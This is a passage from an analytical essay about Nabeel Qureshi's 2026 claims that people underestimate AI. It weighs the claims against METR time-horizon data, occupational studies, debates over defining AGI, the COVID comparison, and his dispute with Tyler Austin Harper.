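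Qureshi has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. Words That Matter's *Nabeel Qureshi* introduces him as chief executive of a startup. On Lenny's Podcast he said that language models had opened up many kinds of work to technology founders and made large organisations more willing to buy from small firms. He probably benefits if customers believe the models work. This is a reason to discount the Cowork post, which is sweeping and favourable. It is a weaker reason to discount his comparisons of Claude and GPT, where he criticises the model he uses most.

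### A time-horizon graph for office work

Qureshi seems to have wanted better evidence than impressions. On 23 February 2026, according to the profile, he called for "the METR graph but for normal white collar tasks", which he thought nobody had yet made. METR's graph shows how models' time horizons have grown. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the current figures on more than a hundred software tasks. In the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

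Some of the paper's other findings show why the graph does not apply to office work. When METR required an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the horizons were roughly five times shorter. If that ratio still held for Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon would fall from 14.5 hours to about three. Few managers would hand over work that fails half the time, so the shorter figure is more useful to them. Models also did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks, which are common in offices. Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark is not designed well enough to justify how much people rely on it, even within software.

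GDPval-AA already provided part of what Qureshi wanted. It compares models on knowledge work from 44 occupations, and Dubach reports that Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 on it by about 144 Elo points. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, a lead of that size means the stronger model should win about 70% of comparisons. The result does not contradict Qureshi's preference for GPT on legal questions, because it averages over many occupations and involves an older GPT. But a ranking of models against each other isn't expressed in units of time, and the top model could still be too unreliable to use.

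A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer a month after his post. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations of AI answers from people who do those jobs. AI performance was already high and improving rapidly across a wide range of work. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a small set of tasks, and substantial evidence of a "rising tide", in which it improves gradually at many tasks, and they contrast this with METR's recent work. The study averaged fewer than six evaluations per task, so it is better evidence about the overall trend than about any single task. It also leaves out work that cannot be done in text, and a worker's rating of an answer does not measure how long someone would need to check and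 correct it.

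## The claim that many people underestimate AI

Qureshi thinks most people have not noticed how good the models have become. He says so in a series of short posts from February and March 2026. The unsigned profile *Nabeel S. Qureshi (@nabeelqu)* quotes these posts, so the wording may be inexact.

The posts mix four claims: many people do not know what current models can do; they get used to each advance and then raise the standard for calling a machine intelligent; they reason badly about sudden changes that occur once a technology passes some threshold; and journalists and educated audiences reward speakers who play AI down. Any of these can be true without the others. A programmer who uses Claude Code all day may still misjudge how it will develop, and an audience that applauds a reassuring claim may know well what the models can do.

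### Judging AI by old models

The first claim is the easiest to document. On 2 January 2025 New Scientist reported an experiment in which language models interviewed simulated patients. The best model collected a complete medical history only 71% of the time, and even then the models did not always reach the right diagnosis. But the researchers had submitted their paper in August 2023, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #99*, and had tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models. METR found that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, the best models could handle tasks about five times as long by the time the article appeared. Medical interviewing may not improve at the same rate, but readers could still learn little from the result about what AI could do that January. The researchers also don't seem to have said how often human doctors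 get a complete history, so it is hard to tell whether 71% is bad.

Free versions cause a similar error. When OpenAI released o1, only paying subscribers could use it, so people who knew AI only from the free version of ChatGPT had never seen a reasoning model. Qureshi wrote on 24 February 2026 that almost every "boomer" he talks to about AI uses ChatGPT or Perplexity, an AI search engine. He did not say which models they use or whether they pay.

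Well-informed people have underestimated AI too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within twelve. The technology writer John Gruber put the forecast in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it. A year later, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he conceded that 90% might well be right and was probably too low, though he still found Amodei's remarks facile. Amodei's forecast seems to have been somewhat early, but it was much closer than Gruber's scepticism.

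The forecaster Ajeya Cotra did not expect models to reach time horizons of 24 hours until the end of 2026. In *AI #157*, Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 14.5 hours that February had mostly invalidated such predictions, though he warned that the estimate was very noisy. He inferred a doubling time of three to four months, at which models would pass 24 hours by about May. Cotra takes rapid progress seriously, so neither ignorance nor a wish to play AI down explains her miss.

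### What a person in 2020 would have thought

On 8 March 2026 Qureshi wrote that a reasonable person in 2020, if shown either Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4 on a high setting, would "have concluded it was AGI". His reasoning seems to be that the standard for AGI must have changed if someone in 2020 would have applied the term to these agents and someone in 2026 will not, since the agents themselves are the same.

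*A Conflict of AI Visions* (RealClearBooks, 2026) reports that technology commentators on X agreed in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived, after updates let Claude Code finish complex programming tasks far more reliably and with less supervision. *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in January that AI had passed human ability by some definitions of AGI.

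Tests do get replaced once models beat them. When a third version of ARC-AGI followed the first two in March 2026, Mowshowitz joked in *AI #161 Part 1* about moving goalposts. But Chollet's definition of AGI calls for a new test as long as anyone can devise one that is easy for people and hard for AI, so his standard has not changed.

The larger difficulty is that people can have good reasons to revise a first impression. In 2020, only humans could turn a plain-English request into working software, and they could also learn a new job and remember last week's meeting, so it made sense to infer those abilities from the programming. Experience with coding agents has since shown that a system can program without having the other abilities. Someone who stops calling an agent AGI after using it for a month may simply have learned more about it. Similarly, many people thought that playing chess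 well would take general intelligence until Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Tyler Cowen gave his first impression of o3 on the day of its release in April 2025, declaring it "AGI, seriously". Marcus replied the next day, almost a year before Qureshi's post, in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He objected that Cowen had ignored the definitions used by the people who coined the term, roughly that AGI can do anything cognitive a human can. He also said Cowen had not explained why o3 passed when earlier models had failed, and listed faults that users had found within hours. Colin Fraser, a persistent sceptic, found that o3 added whole numbers correctly about 87% of the time, where ordinary software would score 100%. Ethan Mollick, who is usually optimistic about AI, allowed at most that o3 was "jagged" AGI, much better at some tasks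 than at others.

The faults were in a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Marcus attributed them to language models reproducing their training data with minor changes, and so often failing when a problem differs subtly from what they have seen. That explanation fits badly with o3's results on the unpublished FrontierMath problems. His point about definitions holds up better. Someone who thought in 2020 that AGI must do all the cognitive work a person can do, and still thinks so, has not changed their standard. On this view, the enthusiasts changed theirs by defining AGI to require fewer abilities.

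Even *AGI is Here*, a post that favours using the term now, calls current agents "minimum viable AGI" and grants that people had expected more, including continuous learning and robot bodies. One reader of the post objected that the agents' competence drops sharply outside coding. A good coding agent arguably meets Qureshi's own looser definition from 2024, so his claim about the person in 2020 may be true, but it does not show whether that person or Marcus has the better definition.

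### The comparison with COVID-19

In his 2024 study, Qureshi wrote that COVID-19 had caught many governments unprepared and that AI's growth could do the same. On 6 February 2026 he wrote that people in general "are bad at reasoning about nonlinearities in AI" and that once the models get good enough, "things just happen really fast". Five days later he accused the media of downplaying AI as they had downplayed COVID until well after the danger was obvious.

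An epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month, and someone who judges by how many sick people they know will see almost nothing for most of that time. AI progress is much slower. If time horizons double every seven months, they take nearly six years to grow a thousandfold, so people have longer to notice and there are more chances for the trend to change.

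A threshold describes AI better. Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right to finish a job. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes 36% of its jobs. At 99%, it finishes 82%. An improvement of four percentage points per step can make an unreliable tool into one people rely on. Programming may have crossed such a threshold that winter. A week after OpenAI and Anthropic launched new coding models, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* that software engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code.

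It is less clear that a whole economy would jump in this way, because people do the tasks that AI can't. If AI can do 5 of the 100 tasks in a project, people do the other 95, and later perhaps 85. But this gradual handover can still produce a sharp speedup near its end. If the tasks take equally long and must be done in sequence, and AI does its share almost instantly, the project goes twice as fast once AI does half the tasks, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. This requires AI to do almost every task. Steps that AI can't shorten, such as a two-year clinical trial, would limit the speedup.

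The comparison is weak evidence that today's sceptics are wrong, because Qureshi chose a case in which the alarm proved right. In 2009 governments bought large stocks of swine flu vaccine and later threw much of it away because the pandemic was milder than they had feared. If newspapers play down false alarms as well as true ones, their tone is little help in judging whether this one is true.

Mowshowitz makes a more careful version of the argument in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a response to a New York Times editorial by Marcus. Someone who heard a warning about COVID in November 2019 and knew nobody who had it in February 2020 could not conclude that the warning was false. Likewise, the absence of AGI today does not count against people who predicted it for a later year, even if they turn out to be wrong.

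### Applause for calling AI a tool

On 19 February 2026 Qureshi jokingly advised anyone who wants to sound smart at elite East Coast conferences to say that "AI is just a tool" and that humans decide how to use it. He wrote that this "reliably gets applause" and will probably keep working "until well into recursive self-improvement", the stage at which AI builds better AI. The joke suggests that the applause isn't evidence that the line is true, because audiences would clap for it whatever AI could do.

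Qureshi named no conference, and the mood may already have been changing. That spring, thezvi's *AI #162* quoted Dean Ball, who thought opinion was shifting among the American elites he could observe on Twitter. Ball expected the old view to return after anything people could present as AI "hitting a wall".

Some people who call AI a tool or a technology have thought about it carefully. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in Science, with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans, that large models are best understood as a cultural technology, like writing or printing, through which people use what others have learned. He later set out this view in Three-Toed Sloth's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Arvind Narayanan told Fortune that AI will do for cognitive work what cranes did for physical work. He and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight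 First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact", and they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Writers who compare AI to printing or electricity still consider it important. They differ from Qureshi mainly about autonomy. A crane stops when its operator lets go of the controls, while a coding agent can work for hours on a single instruction, so the crane becomes a worse comparison as agents work for longer. The other half of the line, that people are responsible for how they use AI, is a moral claim that someone who expects superintelligence next year could also agree with.

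### The dispute with Tyler Austin Harper

Qureshi's longest traceable argument with a critic began with Tyler Austin Harper's article *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, published in The Atlantic on 6 June 2025. Harper called AI a con and wrote that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". In a passage quoted in jsr6720's *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain*, he described them as "impressive probability gadgets" that guess which word is likely to come next.

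On 11 February 2026, Qureshi told Harper on X, "I think you're doing a motte and bailey here." The phrase describes making a bold claim, falling back on a modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold one afterwards. Qureshi said Harper's bold claim was that AI is a con, and he paraphrased the modest one as a narrow technical point about "interiority", whether a model has any inner life.

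The charge is fairer as a criticism of how Harper promoted his article than of the article itself. In a passage quoted in Briefly's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent*, he grants that the technology may be remarkable and useful, and says that calling it a con does not mean "that it will not transform the world". He therefore made the modest claim from the start, and did not retreat to it under pressure. But the journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, reports that Harper kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. The article cannot rebut that claim, because a program with no inner life can still draft contracts, and Harper had himself allowed that AI might transform the world.

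Piper also disputes the technical claim. She asked GPT-2, an old model trained only to continue text, who was president in 1880, and it continued her sentence with invented history. Today's chatbots answer the question because developers train them further, to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. One of her readers replied that this training only shifts the probabilities and that every such model still predicts the next token. The reader is right about how the models produce text, and Piper is right that "likely to come next" no longer describes what developers train them to produce. Neither description settles what the models can do. Piper's better evidence of their abilities is that Claude was rewriting parts of a complicated video game for her while she worked, and fixed a crash after reading the error message in a screenshot.

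On 12 February, the day after the exchange with Harper, Qureshi wrote that Wittgenstein had "demolished the idea" that understanding requires an "inner conscious state". It is unclear whom he was addressing, but the post is relevant to Harper's point. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. The pupil may feel a flash of insight and then write the wrong numbers, or write the right ones and feel nothing. We decide whether he has understood by looking at how he continues the series. If that is correct, Harper cannot show that a model fails to understand a contract just by showing that it has no experiences.

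"Demolished" is too strong, since philosophers still argue about these passages. In the same book, Wittgenstein remarks that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think, and Harper could quote this in his defence. A test based on how the pupil goes on must also count mistakes, so by this standard a model that gets 13% of its additions wrong has not quite understood addition.

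### His complaint about the press

Some press commentary fits Qureshi's description. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* rejects the idea that nobody really understands how language models work, on the grounds that the programmer Andrej Karpathy built a working one in 200 lines of code. Those lines specify how the model learns and calculates, but they do not explain what the billions of numbers inside a large trained model have come to represent, which is what researchers mean when they call it a black box.

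Qureshi has also been careless in making this argument. On 2 February 2026 he complained about the people The New York Times had chosen for a panel on AI and asked whether they were the best it could find. The same day Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, pointed out that he had cropped an image from the newspaper in a way that strengthened his case, and he publicly acknowledged it. Later that month he told Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that one of Byrnes's posts was missing a "hugely important caveat", but the profile does not identify the post or the caveat.

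### Who underestimates AI

Polls give only limited support to the idea that the public dismisses AI. Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, describes American attitudes as ranging mostly from ambivalence to horror. People horrified by a technology do not usually think it trivial, though they may still think it works poorly. The political scientist Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, says that he and other sceptics consider generative AI very real and very dangerous precisely because it does not work as advertised. Polls on whether people like or fear AI cannot distinguish his view from the view that AI is dangerously capable.

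Figures on AI use also have problems. In a survey that Mowshowitz discussed in January 2025, almost 80% of American teenagers had heard of ChatGPT, but only 26% said they used it for homework. He found the second number hard to believe, and another commentator said that teenagers who used it would of course lie. In his complaint about the New York Times panel, Qureshi claimed that more than 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, every day. If he is right, a large part of a cautious and heavily regulated profession has already found AI useful.

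Piper thinks people's views of AI depend on their daily work. In her experience, journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful of it, while economists, analysts and programmers are mostly impressed because they have watched it do things they knew to be hard. She adds that journalists are unusually good at writing, one of the things AI could not yet do as well as they could. This is one writer's impression, but it explains more than a general failure to reason about exponentials would. It also fits Qureshi's complaint about conferences and newspapers better than his remarks about people in general.

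Slow adoption does not prove ignorance either. Qureshi accepted that cost and liability could plausibly explain the missing email drafts. One of Piper's readers, who found Claude Code "shockingly good", asked her whether she would give it a credit card and let it book flights and hotels. The same reader noted that Anthropic, which surely knows what Claude can do, had more than 100 engineering vacancies.

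Correcting for this underestimation can also go too far. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. People who laughed at the idea of AI writing most code were wrong about the direction, but this does not mean that the next decade will bring a century of technological progress. Someone who doubts that it will may still have an accurate view of every model now on sale.
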